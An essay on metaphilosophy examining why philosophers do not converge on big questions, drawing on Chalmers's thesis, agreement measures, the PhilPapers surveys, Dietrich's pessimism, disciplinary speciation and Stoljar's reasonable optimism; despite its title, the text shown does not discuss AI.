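# Why philosophers do not come to agree: the pessimistic explanations, and whether they apply to AI

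## What does it mean to say that philosophy does not converge?

Disagreement is a standing topic in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and what it can achieve. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about free will, the relation of mind and body, the basis of morality and the existence of a god, and able philosophers still hold opposed views on all of them. Mathematicians and natural scientists also disagree, often sharply, but many of their old disputes are over. No astronomer now defends Ptolemy's earth-centred system against Copernicus, for example. Philosophers have proposed many explanations for this contrast. Some blame the kind of argument that philosophy relies on, while others blame the human mind or the academic profession. Choosing between these explanations requires a more precise statement of what they have to explain than "philosophers never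 agree".

### An old complaint

Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of Greek scepticism from around AD 200, lists five patterns of argument for suspending judgement. The first starts from the "interminable conflict" among both philosophers and ordinary people. If someone offers a proof to end the conflict, the sceptic asks for a proof of its premises, and keeps asking until that person argues in a circle or assumes something without proof. An opponent may then assume the opposite with equal right.

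Sextus made this complaint about every subject, including what the senses show. Kant gave it its modern form, a comparison between metaphysics and the sciences, in the two prefaces to his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781 and 1787). He called metaphysics a battlefield of endless controversies on which nobody had ever won an inch of ground and kept it, while logic, mathematics and physics had each found the secure path of a science. He also claimed to have solved every metaphysical problem, or at least to have supplied the key, but later philosophers disagreed about whether he had.

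### Three questions and a thesis

David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) gives the most careful recent version of the complaint. It separates three questions. The Existence Question is whether philosophy makes any progress. The Comparison Question is whether it makes as much progress as science. The Explanation Question is why it does not make more, and it arises only for someone who has answered no to at least one of the other two. In Chalmers's experience, most disputes about progress concern the Existence Question, with pessimists denying that there is any progress and optimists answering with examples. He thinks the optimists are obviously right but that this settles little, since philosophy could make progress and still make less than science.

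His own answer to the Comparison Question is that philosophy has seen no large collective convergence to the truth on its big questions. Most of the terms in this answer need to be defined.

The *big questions* are the questions that philosophers of a given time consider central. Chalmers gives examples but no official list. He expects that any philosopher could write down ten or so and that the lists would overlap a good deal, so one could define a field's big questions by asking its members. To compare fields, it helps to phrase each question as a choice among a few options that together cover every possibility. For example, "What is the mind?" becomes "Is the mind wholly physical, or not?"

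Convergence should be measured on the questions that were big at the start of the period under study, say in 1809, rather than on those that are big now. Disagreement is a large part of what makes a question big, so a list drawn up today would omit whatever people had settled in the meantime, and physics would also seem not to converge.

*Collective convergence* is an increase, over a period, in how far a community agrees on an answer. Where nobody has specified the answer, Chalmers uses the one that dominates at the end of the period. If nine in ten philosophers accept a view today and nine in ten accepted it two centuries ago, there has been no convergence on it, so a single survey of living philosophers cannot measure convergence by itself. One philosopher or school may also have reasoned their way to the truth without persuading the others, which would not count as collective convergence.

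Chalmers counts convergence as *large* if it matches that of the hard sciences over the same period, and he includes mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology among these. He leaves out the social sciences, which have arguably converged less. So no fixed percentage of agreement counts as large. Oddly, the thesis could become false without any philosopher changing their mind, if the sciences stalled for long enough. They have not stalled, but they include some unusually successful fields, so philosophy could fall short of this benchmark and still be doing fairly well.

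The phrase *to the truth* is there because a community can also come to agree on a mistake, which would be regress. It requires assuming that the questions have correct answers, and it adds a step to the argument. Chalmers first claims, on empirical grounds, that philosophers have not converged as much as scientists have. He then infers that they have not converged on the truth as much either. This inference could fail if scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers moved slowly towards the truth. Chalmers replies that agreement among scientists is at least as likely to track the truth as agreement among philosophers, which is hard to dispute.

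The objection from the history of science, that most scientific theories eventually turn out to be false, is much weaker for coarse questions. Biologists may have many details of evolution wrong and still be right that living species share ancestors.

### How to measure agreement

If convergence is a rise in agreement, someone has to say how much agreement a given split of opinion amounts to. Chalmers leaves the choice of measure open but suggests one that researchers use to check whether several people who classify the same material classify it alike. Its inventor, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

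agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that people agree no more than they would by chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. Two people tossing coins would match on about half the items, and the observers' score is only 0.095.

When a community answers a question with two options, the observed disagreement is the probability that two members picked at random give different answers. If a share *p* of a large community chooses one option, that probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the disagreement expected by chance is set at one half, as if everybody had tossed a fair coin, the score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). This equals (2*p* − 1)², the square of the majority's lead over the minority.

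| Split of opinion | Probability that two members disagree | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 75/25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 95/5 | 0.095 | 0.81 |
| 100/0 | 0 | 1 |

On this measure, a 60 per cent majority counts as almost no agreement. The score rises faster as opinion nears unanimity. A move from 50/50 to 75/25 adds 0.25, while a move from 75/25 to 100/0 adds 0.75. Chalmers wants a measure weighted in this way because the sciences so often reach near-unanimity.

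Fixing the disagreement expected by chance at one half is a simplification. Krippendorff estimates it from the pooled answers. His two observers used one class fourteen times and the other six, so the expected disagreement was about 0.44. Using one half instead would have given them a score of 0.2. The pooled estimate is useless for a single question, because the pool then contains only the answers to that question. Observed and expected disagreement are equal, and the score is zero whether the answers split 60/40 or 95/5, so the original measure needs a batch of questions. The simplified measure can be applied to one question at a time, but it assumes that people without any insight would pick each option equally often. With three options the expected disagreement rises from one half to two thirds, so scores for questions with different numbers of options need different baselines.

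The simplified score is also defective as a measure of convergence, because it does not depend on *which* answer people agree on. Suppose that 95 per cent of philosophers accepted some doctrine in 1809 and 95 per cent reject it now. The score is 0.81 at both dates, although on Chalmers's definition the community has converged heavily on rejecting the doctrine. One can fix this by scoring agreement on a named answer and setting the score to zero while that answer has less than half the support.

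### Why the thesis is weaker than "no progress"

Someone can accept everything Chalmers claims and still believe that philosophy has made a lot of progress. Chalmers shows this by removing the conditions in his thesis one at a time.

Without the word "large", the claim would be that philosophers have not converged on the truth at all, which is doubtful. They appear to have moved a long way towards atheism and a short way towards physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. Chalmers takes the big questions of 1809 and suggests that 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers may have held true answers to them in 2009 than in 1809. The figure is a guess, and it depends on the movement having been in the right direction, which a theist would deny.

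The thesis would be plainly false without the word "big", because philosophers have come to agree on some smaller questions. They once commonly took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which a person has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and almost all philosophers now accept that such a belief is not knowledge. Most results of this sort rule out one specific view but leave the big question, in this case what knowledge is, unanswered.

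Philosophers have also made gains other than agreement on true answers. They understand the reasons for and against the main positions far better than their predecessors did, and they have found positions that nobody had conceived of before. Unlike Chalmers, Eric Dietrich has to explain these gains away, because he denies that philosophy has made any progress.

Chalmers gives agreement so much weight because people value collective knowledge. An individual may know the answer to a disputed question. Chalmers thinks he would still know that he is conscious, for example, however many philosophers denied that consciousness exists. But a community does not collectively know an answer if its experts seriously disagree about it. Even if some philosophers know whether the will is free, philosophers cannot tell the public the answer in the way that physicists can tell the public what matter consists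 of.

Shan (2022) argues in *Philosophy doesn't need a concept of progress* that defining progress as consensus does not help us understand what philosophers have achieved. Progress, for Shan, is comparative, so progress by consensus would require that a better consensus regularly replace an older one. This has rarely happened in the history of philosophy. For example, logical empiricism dominated the philosophy of science in the first half of the twentieth century, but after philosophers abandoned it, no new consensus on how scientific theories change took its place.

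This is reasonable advice to historians, but it does not resolve Chalmers's problem, because Shan takes the scarcity of consensus as a premise. Anyone who dislikes the word "progress" can drop it and still ask why philosophers have not come to agree.

### The contrast test

An explanation of why philosophers do not come to agree has to show why philosophy differs from mathematics and the sciences, and why these particular questions remain disputed. These two requirements form a contrast test for any proposed cause. Both come from the way Chalmers criticises existing explanations.

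Philosophers' attachment to the views on which they built their careers does not by itself explain why philosophy fails to converge. Many philosophers no doubt cling to such views, but so do physicists and biologists, and their fields converged anyway. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such factors alone account for the difference between the mind–body problem and the human genome project. A defender of this explanation has to add something that is true of philosophy but not of science. They could propose, for instance, that philosophical claims are so far from any data that a stubborn opponent can hold out indefinitely.

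The demand about particular questions is easier to overlook. If a hospital ward discharges every patient who recovers, that rule explains why everybody on the ward is ill, but not why one patient has been there for thirty years while others went home within a week. Similarly, questions may leave philosophy once somebody finds a method for settling them, which would explain why the questions that remain are unsettled. It would not explain why free will is among them and the motion of the planets is not. Philosophers call an explanation *de dicto* if it concerns whatever fits a description, such as "question still in philosophy", and *de re* if it concerns the things themselves. Unless people settled some questions and not others by sheer luck, the difference must be due to something about the unsettled questions or about how they relate to human minds.

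Chalmers compares a complete explanation of why philosophers do not converge to a lock and a key. The lock is whatever is distinctive about philosophical questions, and the key is human psychology or the organisation of human inquiry, which fits the lock badly. He also allows that the questions may be hard for any reasoner, though he finds this less plausible and admits it is unclear what such difficulty would consist of.

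A cause that fails the contrast test may still be part of the explanation. Career attachment cannot by itself produce the contrast with science, but it could well make disagreement worse in a field where something else already hinders agreement. Chalmers reviews seven explanations and thinks each may be partly correct, but he finds that even all seven together do not explain the lock well.

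## How good is the evidence that philosophers have not converged?

Philosophers who complain about the lack of agreement in their field mostly rely on their own experience. Peter van Inwagen, an American metaphysician whom Chalmers quotes in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, wrote in 2004 that "there is almost no thesis in philosophy about which philosophers agree". He thought the few exceptions were claims that some particular view is wrong. He conceded that physicists disagree in much the same way about the newest questions in elementary particle physics. But they also have a large body of theory and measurement that none of them disputes, and philosophers have hardly anything of the kind.

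Van Inwagen's claim is about what a group of people believe, so one can check it by asking them.

### The survey of 2009

In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers sent the PhilPapers survey, named after an online index of philosophical research, to about 2,000 members of 99 leading philosophy departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. Most of these departments specialise in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. About 47 per cent of the recipients, 931 people, replied. Bourget and Chalmers published the results in *What do philosophers believe?* (2013). Many other people also took the survey, bringing the total to 3,226, but the percentages below cover only the 931.

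The questionnaire had thirty questions with two to four options each. Respondents could accept an option or lean towards it, and the published figures combine the two. They could also give another answer, such as that they were undecided or that the question was too unclear.

Only one view had more than 80 per cent support: non-sceptical realism about the external world (82), which holds that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it. Three views had more than 70 per cent: scientific realism (75), atheism (73) and the existence of a priori knowledge, which does not depend on experience (71). Another three had more than 60 per cent: that one should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five (68), that moral judgements state something true or false (66), and that some sentences are true purely because of what they mean (65). On the remaining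 23 questions the leading view had less than 60 per cent.

The table gives the results for five old questions, along with the results of a second survey in 2020. On free will, compatibilists think people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Libertarians think people act freely and that earlier causes therefore do not determine everything. In normative ethics, the theory of what makes acts right, deontologists start from duties, consequentialists from good outcomes, and virtue ethicists from good character.

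| Question | Answers in 2009 (%) | Answers in 2020 (%) | Agreement score, 2009 | Agreement score, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | realism 82, scepticism 5, idealism 4, other 9 | realism 83, scepticism 4, idealism 4, other 9 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| God | atheism 73, theism 15, other 13 | atheism 74, theism 13, other 13 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Free will | compatibilism 59, libertarianism 14, no free will 12, other 15 | compatibilism 63, libertarianism 13, no free will 10, other 14 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
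| Mind | physicalism 57, non-physicalism 27, other 16 | physicalism 57, non-physicalism 26, other 17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Normative ethics | deontology 26, consequentialism 24, virtue ethics 18, other 32 | deontology 23, consequentialism 21, virtue ethics 18, other 38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The scores use the simplified measure of agreement from the previous section and leave out answers of "other". Leaving them out makes agreement look higher than it is, since some people who answered "other" rejected every option offered.

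A single survey sets an upper limit on how much philosophers have converged, though it cannot measure the actual amount. If agreement about normative ethics scores 0.01 today, it cannot have risen by more than 0.01 since 1809, however divided philosophers were then. For questions about the mind, the limit is about 0.12. It is much higher for atheism, and since few philosophers professed atheism in 1809, most of the present agreement on it is probably the result of convergence.

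Chalmers counts eight of the thirty questions as big questions of the past: the five in the table and those about the sources of knowledge, the status of morality and philosophical naturalism. Only the questions about God and the external world have an answer with more than 60 per cent support. He discounts the agreement about the external world, because the bigger question is arguably *how* we know about it. The 2020 survey supports him, because philosophers largely agree that the sceptic about the external world is wrong but disagree about why. Asked for the strongest reply to the sceptic, 23 per cent chose a pragmatic reply, 22 per cent chose the reply that an external world best explains our experience, and four other replies shared most of the rest.

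### What changed in eleven years

The second survey, in October and November 2020, had a much wider target group, which included regular faculty in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of the 7,685 philosophers in this group, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. All respondents were asked forty questions, including the original thirty, and each of sixty additional new questions was put to a random sixth of them.

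The target group changed between the surveys, so the new totals cannot be compared directly with the old. PhilPapers therefore offers three narrower comparisons: the 99 departments of 2009 with 100 comparable ones in 2020, the same departments in both years, and the same people's answers in both years. The 2020 column in the table uses the 100 comparable departments, where 648 people replied.

The main measure of change is the *swing* towards an answer, which is the change in the percentage who chose it between the two dates, minus the change in the average percentage for all the listed answers to that question. The swings on any question therefore add up to zero. Subtracting the average corrects for a general drift towards "other", which matters here because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several options at once. But the measure can mislead, because an answer can have a positive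 swing while losing support. The Humean view of laws of nature, that they are only regularities in what happens, had a swing of 4.3 points in its favour, one of the largest in the survey, although its support fell slightly, from 24.7 to 24.4 per cent. The swing was positive because the rival view lost almost nine points, mostly to "other".

The largest swing was 7.5 points against invariantism, the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every conversation. Non-classical logic gained 6.7 points, compatibilism about free will 3.5, atheism 1.8 and physicalism 1.1. Some changes favoured a view that already led, such as compatibilism, but others favoured a minority view, such as the Humean view of laws, so not all of them brought philosophers closer together. The leading answer changed on two questions, about aesthetic value and moral motivation.

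Hardly any of the changes in the table are large enough to interpret. With 931 respondents in one year and 648 in the other, a figure near 60 per cent could shift by four or five points just because of who happened to reply. None of the changes clearly exceeds that.

Among the people who answered both times, most swings were below two points. This fits the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, but does not prove it, because a swing is a net figure. If fifty people had become physicalists while fifty others stopped being physicalists, the swing would be zero. Comparing these people with departments suggests that new appointments account for some of the change. For example, departments swung 4.3 points towards a priori knowledge, while support for it among the people who answered twice fell from 73.9 to 71.5 per cent.

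Eleven years is also a very short time in which to detect convergence. Support for compatibilism rose by 3.7 percentage points between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, a change barely distinguishable from noise. Yet if it kept rising at that rate for another century, it would gain about 34 points and reach 96 per cent, which would be a dramatic convergence. So the two surveys rule out a sudden rush towards agreement but provide little evidence about slower movements.

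They also provide no data on scientists. Chalmers notes that a proper test would need surveys from 1809 and 1909 that asked philosophers, mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists what the big questions in their field were and how they would answer them. He predicts that these would show far less convergence in philosophy than in the other fields. That seems reasonable, although scientists also have big open questions, such as how life began.

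### Who answered, and what they were asked

Both surveys mainly record the opinions of one philosophical tradition. In 2020, 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents described themselves as analytic and 113 as continental, a term for a family of traditions from France and Germany. The organisers included no questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions because they could not find any that were both familiar to enough respondents and suited to multiple choice. We therefore cannot learn from the surveys whether specialists in Indian philosophy, for example, have settled questions of their own.

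The bias probably strengthens the evidence for the narrower claim that philosophers disagree. The respondents have similar training and read the same books, so they should find it easier to agree than philosophers in general, but they are still divided. The wider 2020 sample fits this, since atheism had 67 per cent support there, compared with 74 per cent in the leading departments, and physicalism had 52 per cent, compared with 57.

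The choice of questions biases the survey in the opposite direction, towards disagreement. The organisers drew up their list in 2009, so it mostly leaves out questions that philosophers had settled by then. The count of 23 questions without a 60 per cent majority is therefore weak evidence about philosophy as a whole. The results on free will and the mind are better evidence, because these questions were already central two centuries ago.

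Another objection is that only specialists should count, since we would measure agreement in chemistry by polling chemists. This makes a large difference on the existence of God. Leaving out "other" answers, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists in the 2020 survey, compared with 17 per cent of the other respondents. Believers may be more likely to choose the subject, or studying it may change people's minds, and we cannot separate these explanations using the survey. Either way, the clearest case of convergence on a big question is mostly among philosophers who do not work on it.

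### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Lists of open problems from the past avoid part of this difficulty, because the people who wrote them could not know which problems would be solved. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the coming century. Chalmers reports that mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them, with universal consensus, and partly solved seven, with partial consensus. He compares these with the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of those questions, and he says they have come close on almost none.

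The 2020 survey shows roughly how many philosophers now share Russell's views. Russell argued that physical objects exist independently of our minds, and about 80 per cent of respondents accept some version of this view. He held that we have a priori knowledge (73 per cent agree) and that a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact (51 per cent). He also believed in universals, such as whiteness, which exist outside space and time, but only about 20 per cent accept them today. Without a survey from 1912, we cannot say how much of this agreement is new.

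The two lists differ considerably. Hilbert was setting targets for research and had good reason to choose problems that mathematicians could hope to solve. Russell was writing a short introduction for general readers. He did not number his questions, so the total depends on how one divides up his chapters. Each list also reflects one man's judgement, whereas Chalmers defines a big question by the judgement of the whole field.

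These differences weaken the comparison but do not account for the whole gap. Even if we discounted half of Hilbert's solved problems as easy, mathematicians would still be about five ahead. A more serious limit is that the comparison covers only mathematics. Chalmers expects a similar pattern in physics, chemistry and biology, but he has no list of problems for those fields.

Hilbert's first problem illustrates the contrast. The problem is whether any set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The *continuum hypothesis* is the claim that there is none. Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot refute it, Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it, and mathematicians accept both results. That leaves the philosophical question of whether the hypothesis is nevertheless definitely true or definitely false. In 2020, 38 per cent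 of the philosophers who answered this question said that it is one or the other, 29 per cent said that it is neither, and 34 per cent gave some other answer.

### Has nothing changed since the Pre-Socratics?

A few philosophers draw a much stronger conclusion from this evidence. Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, claims that philosophers still wrestle with exactly the same problems as the Pre-Socratics, the Greek thinkers before Socrates, and have made no progress on them. He thinks they have mistaken keeping up to date, with modern logic and vocabulary, for progress.

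Dietrich argues that in science a younger generation takes up the better theory, and that this never happens in philosophy. His case does not depend on philosophers being unusually stubborn. He says scientists are just as stubborn, and that Einstein apparently died believing quantum mechanics was wrong.

To show the difference, he imagines Aristotle transported to a modern campus. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and that the same equations explain a falling apple and the moon's orbit. He faints, and lectures on cosmology and biology have the same effect. Then he attends a metaphysics class on essences, where he understands everything and raises his hand to correct some errors. In an ethics class, he immediately recognises virtue ethics and again finds that the professor has left out important details.

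The story works because the reader finds it plausible, and it is. Many philosophers still defend an ethics like Aristotle's, as the survey figures for virtue ethics confirm, while physicists have abandoned his physics. But the result depends on which classes he attends. Dietrich says that metaphysicians now use logics that Aristotle could not have imagined, so he would presumably have been as lost in a class on those as he was in the physics lecture. In a class on political philosophy, he would have found nobody willing to defend his doctrine that some people are slaves by nature.

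Dietrich anticipates the example of slavery. He replies that activists and politicians changed people's minds about it and that philosophers had to catch up. Philosophers also cannot agree on *why* slavery is wrong, which he considers the only part of the question that is their job. The survey shows the same pattern on other moral questions. In 2020, 82 per cent of respondents thought abortion in the first three months permissible and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible, while no general theory of right action had more than 37 per cent. But philosophers once disagreed about slavery and no longer do, so their opinion has converged regardless of who deserves the credit.

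He also argues from reading habits. Physicists accept Einstein's theories, so they learn them from modern textbooks rather than from his papers of 1905 and 1916. Philosophers keep going back to Frege, Wittgenstein and Mill because they regard these authors' conclusions only as interesting and important, not as true. This is a good observation, but Frege is an awkward example, because he also invented the logic of "all" and "some" that every philosophy student now learns from textbooks, in a notation he never used.

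When colleagues cite new concepts as signs of progress, Dietrich asks where the true theories are, and where the widespread agreement on them is. This standard is so high that only an agreed positive theory could meet it. He explains their resistance as a form of *anosognosia*, a condition in which patients deny an obvious disability, such as blindness or paralysis. He suggests that philosophers deny that their field never advances because they can't bear to be drawing salaries, often from the state, for working in such a field.

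In the 2020 survey only 4 per cent of respondents said that there is no philosophical progress. Some 47 per cent said that there is a little and 42 per cent that there is a lot. Dietrich could take this as a measure of how far the condition has spread. But a diagnosis of anosognosia presupposes that the patient really has the disability, so it cannot help to show that philosophy makes no progress. Anyone with an unpopular opinion could diagnose the majority in the same way. (His explanation of the standoff itself, that philosophical questions look different from clashing points of view, does not depend on the diagnosis.)

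### Small and negative results

The best evidence against Dietrich is a set of results that the Pre-Socratics did not have, though they are too modest to answer a big question. In 1902 Russell showed that one of the axioms from which Frege had tried to derive arithmetic leads to a contradiction, and nobody has since defended Frege's system as it stood. David Lewis gave a formal argument that the probability of "if A, then B" does not always equal the probability of B given A. Philosophers have also largely abandoned the theory that we directly perceive mental items called sense data and only infer the existence of physical objects. Russell took sense data for granted in 1912, but only 5 per cent of survey respondents accepted the theory in 2020.

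Gettier's refutation of the view that knowledge is justified true belief is the standard example of such a result. Yet in the 2020 survey, 24 per cent of the roughly 1,000 people who answered a question on the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards "justified true belief". Some may have had an improved version of the old analysis in mind, and the question was not about Gettier's cases themselves. Specialists in the theory of knowledge were also somewhat less likely to choose this answer. Even so, 24 per cent is a large share for a view that almost every philosopher supposedly rejects, so agreement on negative theses may be less complete than philosophers assume when they cite it.

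Dietrich gives an example of a negative result that did not last. Many philosophers once held that "water is H₂O" is true but might have been false. In 1970 Saul Kripke argued that identities of this kind, if true, could not have been false, and most of his colleagues gave up the older view. By 1975 Allan Gibbard was defending a version of it, and both positions still have supporters. Negative results seem to last best when they come with a proof, as Russell's did, though the case of sense data shows that they can last without one.

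This is enough to refute the claim that philosophers have gained nothing. The 2009 survey also counts against van Inwagen's "almost no thesis". He allowed for negative exceptions, but more than 70 per cent of those surveyed shared a positive view on three questions, and more than 80 per cent did on a fourth. Chalmers's claim that there has been no *large* convergence on the *big* questions is consistent with all these cases. The evidence for the philosophical side of his claim is strong, because the low scores for the mind and normative ethics leave little room for past convergence. The scientific side rests on Hilbert's list and the common knowledge that physicists, chemists and biologists have settled a great deal.

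## Does philosophy look stuck only because solved questions leave it?

Philosophers' most popular explanation for their poor record of reaching agreement is that the record leaves out their successes. When people find a method for settling some kind of question, they build a new discipline around the method and stop calling the question philosophical. This leaves philosophy with the questions nobody yet knows how to settle. Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, calls this process *disciplinary speciation*.

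In the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell wrote that once definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, "this subject ceases to be called philosophy" and becomes a separate science. His examples were psychology and the study of the heavens, and he pointed out that Newton's great work was about the mathematical principles of "natural philosophy". He concluded that the uncertainty of philosophy is to a great extent "more apparent than real". But he thought this was only part of the truth, because some questions, such as whether the universe has a purpose, seemed to him insoluble for the human intellect as it now is.

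### How a question becomes a science

Godfrey-Smith (2013), in *On the Relations Between Philosophy and Science*, gives associationism as an example of a philosophical doctrine that gradually took a recognisably scientific form. Associationism is the theory that thinking consists of ideas that have become linked, for instance because they often occurred together. Philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and Alexander Bain defended it largely by reflecting on ordinary mental life. From around 1900, researchers who disagreed about learning could run the same experiment. Edward Thorndike timed how quickly cats learned to escape from boxes, and Ivan Pavlov measured how much dogs salivated at a signal that had regularly come before food.

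Economics and logic have similar histories. Adam Smith was a professor of moral philosophy before he wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, and economists later added statistics and mathematical models. Mathematicians and computer scientists now do much of the research in logic, although philosophers still teach it. Questions have moved from philosophy to linguistics more recently. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys by uttering it, and linguists now study the difference. Chalmers also gives as examples the young science of consciousness and formal semantics, which states exact rules for how a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words.

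Some people conclude that philosophy has been very successful. *Philosophy's Progress, If You Don't Care Whether It's Called Philosophy*, on Daily Nous, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who sees significant progress in philosophy and says "we just don't always name it as such". Chalmers is less sure that philosophy as we understand it deserves the credit for physics, since the word once covered a different and broader field. We can study the effect of solved questions leaving philosophy without deciding whether philosophy deserves the credit for solving them.

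### A model of the selection effect

Suppose philosophers start with 100 questions. In each generation people solve a tenth of those that remain, and every solved question moves to a new science. After one generation 90 are left, after two 81, and after *n* generations 100 × 0.9ⁿ. After ten generations, or about three centuries, 35 are left. People have solved 65 of the 100 questions, but all the questions still called philosophy are unsolved.

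The field would look the same if people had been much less successful. If they had solved one in a hundred of the remaining questions each generation, they would have solved just under 10 per cent of the stock after ten generations, and the questions left would again all be unsolved. We therefore cannot infer the rate of success from the state of the remaining questions. Any field that gave away whatever it settled would fit van Inwagen's complaint that the cutting edge of philosophy "is pretty much the whole of it". Physics would fit it too if physicists had transferred each established result to the engineering faculty.

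Philosophers have kept some of their solved questions, such as whether Frege's axioms are consistent. Other solved questions have dropped off the list of big questions without starting a science. Chalmers's example is whether all people are equal, which philosophers came to agree on as the rest of society did.

Chalmers's definition of convergence avoids the selection effect because it follows the questions that were big at the start of the period, even if they later leave philosophy. Physics had already left by 1809. Chalmers accepts that psychology, logic, linguistics and economics split off later, but thinks they resolved too few of the big questions of 1809 or 1909 to bring philosophy's convergence close to that of the hard sciences. Someone who replies that philosophy has converged less only because its most successful parts have left concedes his thesis and offers an explanation for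 it.

His estimate of what the later sciences resolved is a judgement, not the result of a historical survey. Russell's book allows a rough check. If people settled a tenth of the remaining questions in each generation, they should have settled 27 per cent of Russell's questions in the first ninety years after he wrote. If he raised twelve questions, the chance that all of them would still be open is about 2 per cent, but by Chalmers's count philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of them. The number twelve is arbitrary, and Russell may have picked questions he expected to last. Still, these questions seem to have been much harder than the model assumes.

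### What the new sciences left behind

In the model, each question also either stays in philosophy or leaves it whole, but new sciences have often taken over part of a question and left the rest. Psychologists have learned a great deal about memory, perception and learning but have done little to settle whether the mind is wholly physical. Linguists have not really settled the deepest philosophical questions about meaning. Chalmers thinks logic and physics came closer to settling the earlier questions in their fields, though arguably they too left some of the biggest ones open.

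A defender of speciation can reply that the smaller questions the new sciences settled became the big questions of those sciences. This would explain the contrast at issue, which is that those sciences have converged more than philosophy. Chalmers grants the point but still wants to know why the original big questions have been so hard to answer. Those questions stayed in philosophy, so the departure of solved questions cannot explain why they are hard.

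His more general objection, which the hospital ward illustrated, is that speciation does not explain why these particular questions remain. To make this precise, suppose that in another version of the model only 70 of the 100 questions can be solved by any method people will find, so the other 30 are never solved. Each generation solves a quarter of the solvable questions that remain.

| After ten generations | All 100 questions equally easy to solve | 70 solvable, 30 not |
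|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 65 | 66 |
| Questions left | 35 | 34 |
| Unsolvable questions among those left | 0 | 30 |
| Solutions expected in the next generation | 3.5 | 1 |

Solved questions leave philosophy in both versions, and the totals are almost identical. If all the questions are equally easy, the ones that remain have been unlucky, and philosophers can expect to lose a tenth of them in the next generation. In the other version, most of the remaining questions will stay forever because of something about them or about us. The fate of Russell's questions counts against pure luck. If luck isn't the explanation, then differences between the questions explain why some left and others stayed, but we can't learn from speciation what those differences are.

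### Solved problems with successors

Speciation concerns questions that leave philosophy. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar argues that philosophers have also solved many problems that seem never to have left. In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* he defends what he calls reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their problems and should expect to solve reasonably many more. He thinks people overlook the solutions because each solved problem tends to have a successor on the same topic, often with the same name.

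His main example is the mind–body problem as Descartes formulated it in the seventeenth century. Descartes held that matter is simply extension, the spatial property that geometry describes. The problem can then be stated as a conflict between three claims:

1. Every truth is about extension or follows from truths about extension.
2. Truths about thought are not about extension and do not follow from truths about extension.
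3. There are truths about thought, such as the truth that I am thinking.

The opening claim is materialism as Descartes understood it. He rejected it, concluding that mind and matter are distinct. His argument required understanding both clearly enough to see that neither is the other. It was plausible that we understood matter that clearly as long as matter was thought to be extension, because geometry gives us a very clear understanding of extension.

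After Descartes's death, scientists and philosophers came to believe that matter fills space and is not the same thing as space. They didn't know what fills it, so nobody could claim to understand matter well enough to rule out that it thinks. Descartes may still have been right that geometry cannot account for thought, but a materialist can agree with that. Stoljar therefore considers the problem solved. Even the truths about a stone are not all about extension, so the claim that every truth is about extension was wrong for a reason unrelated to minds.

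Stoljar calls such conflicts *boundary problems* because one of the claims limits what can be true, known or reasonably believed. He thinks people often solve them by giving up the limit. Hume argued that it is never rational to infer from observed cases to unobserved ones. On Stoljar's reading, this argument assumes that the premises of a good inference must guarantee its conclusion, which philosophers now deny. In an article for Oxford University Press, *Philosophy* (2018), Stoljar adds two cases from around 1960. W. V. O. Quine asked how there can be facts about meaning if behaviour must determine them but does not. Most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists have since denied that behaviour must determine meaning. Philosophers of history asked how historical events can have causes if causes require strict laws and history has none, until Donald Davidson and others showed that the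 link between causes and laws could be looser.

If Stoljar is right, surveys of philosophers' current opinions are poor evidence that philosophy fails to make progress. Researchers in every field disagree about the questions they are working on now, and philosophers no longer work on the problems they have solved.

### What a pessimist can answer

A pessimist such as Dietrich will say that the successor is the old problem in new words. The Wilson Quarterly's *Philosophy's Inertia* quotes him as saying that philosophy "morphs and transforms to stay current". Replacing "extension" with "whatever physics describes" in Descartes's three claims gives roughly the problem philosophers of mind discuss today.

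Stoljar replies that the two problems differ, since today's does not depend on identifying matter with extension. Only the topic has lasted, as happens in other fields. Scientists have long asked about the origin of the universe, but nobody infers that cosmology has made no progress. A solution can also be progress even if it raises another question. If a historian establishes that the First World War caused the Second, others can then ask what caused the First, but the historian has still found something out.

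This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a lasting topic proves a lack of progress. But the solution to Descartes's problem settled less than the historian's result did. Someone who asks what caused the First World War can take the answer about the Second as given, and historians who had blamed something else for the Second have lost the argument. The rejection of Descartes's theory of matter defeated one argument for dualism, but it left philosophers with the same choice between materialism and dualism, and the 2020 survey found them still divided. Descartes also cared about that choice. The title page of the second edition of his *Meditations* promised a demonstration that the human soul is distinct from the body, and did not mention extension.

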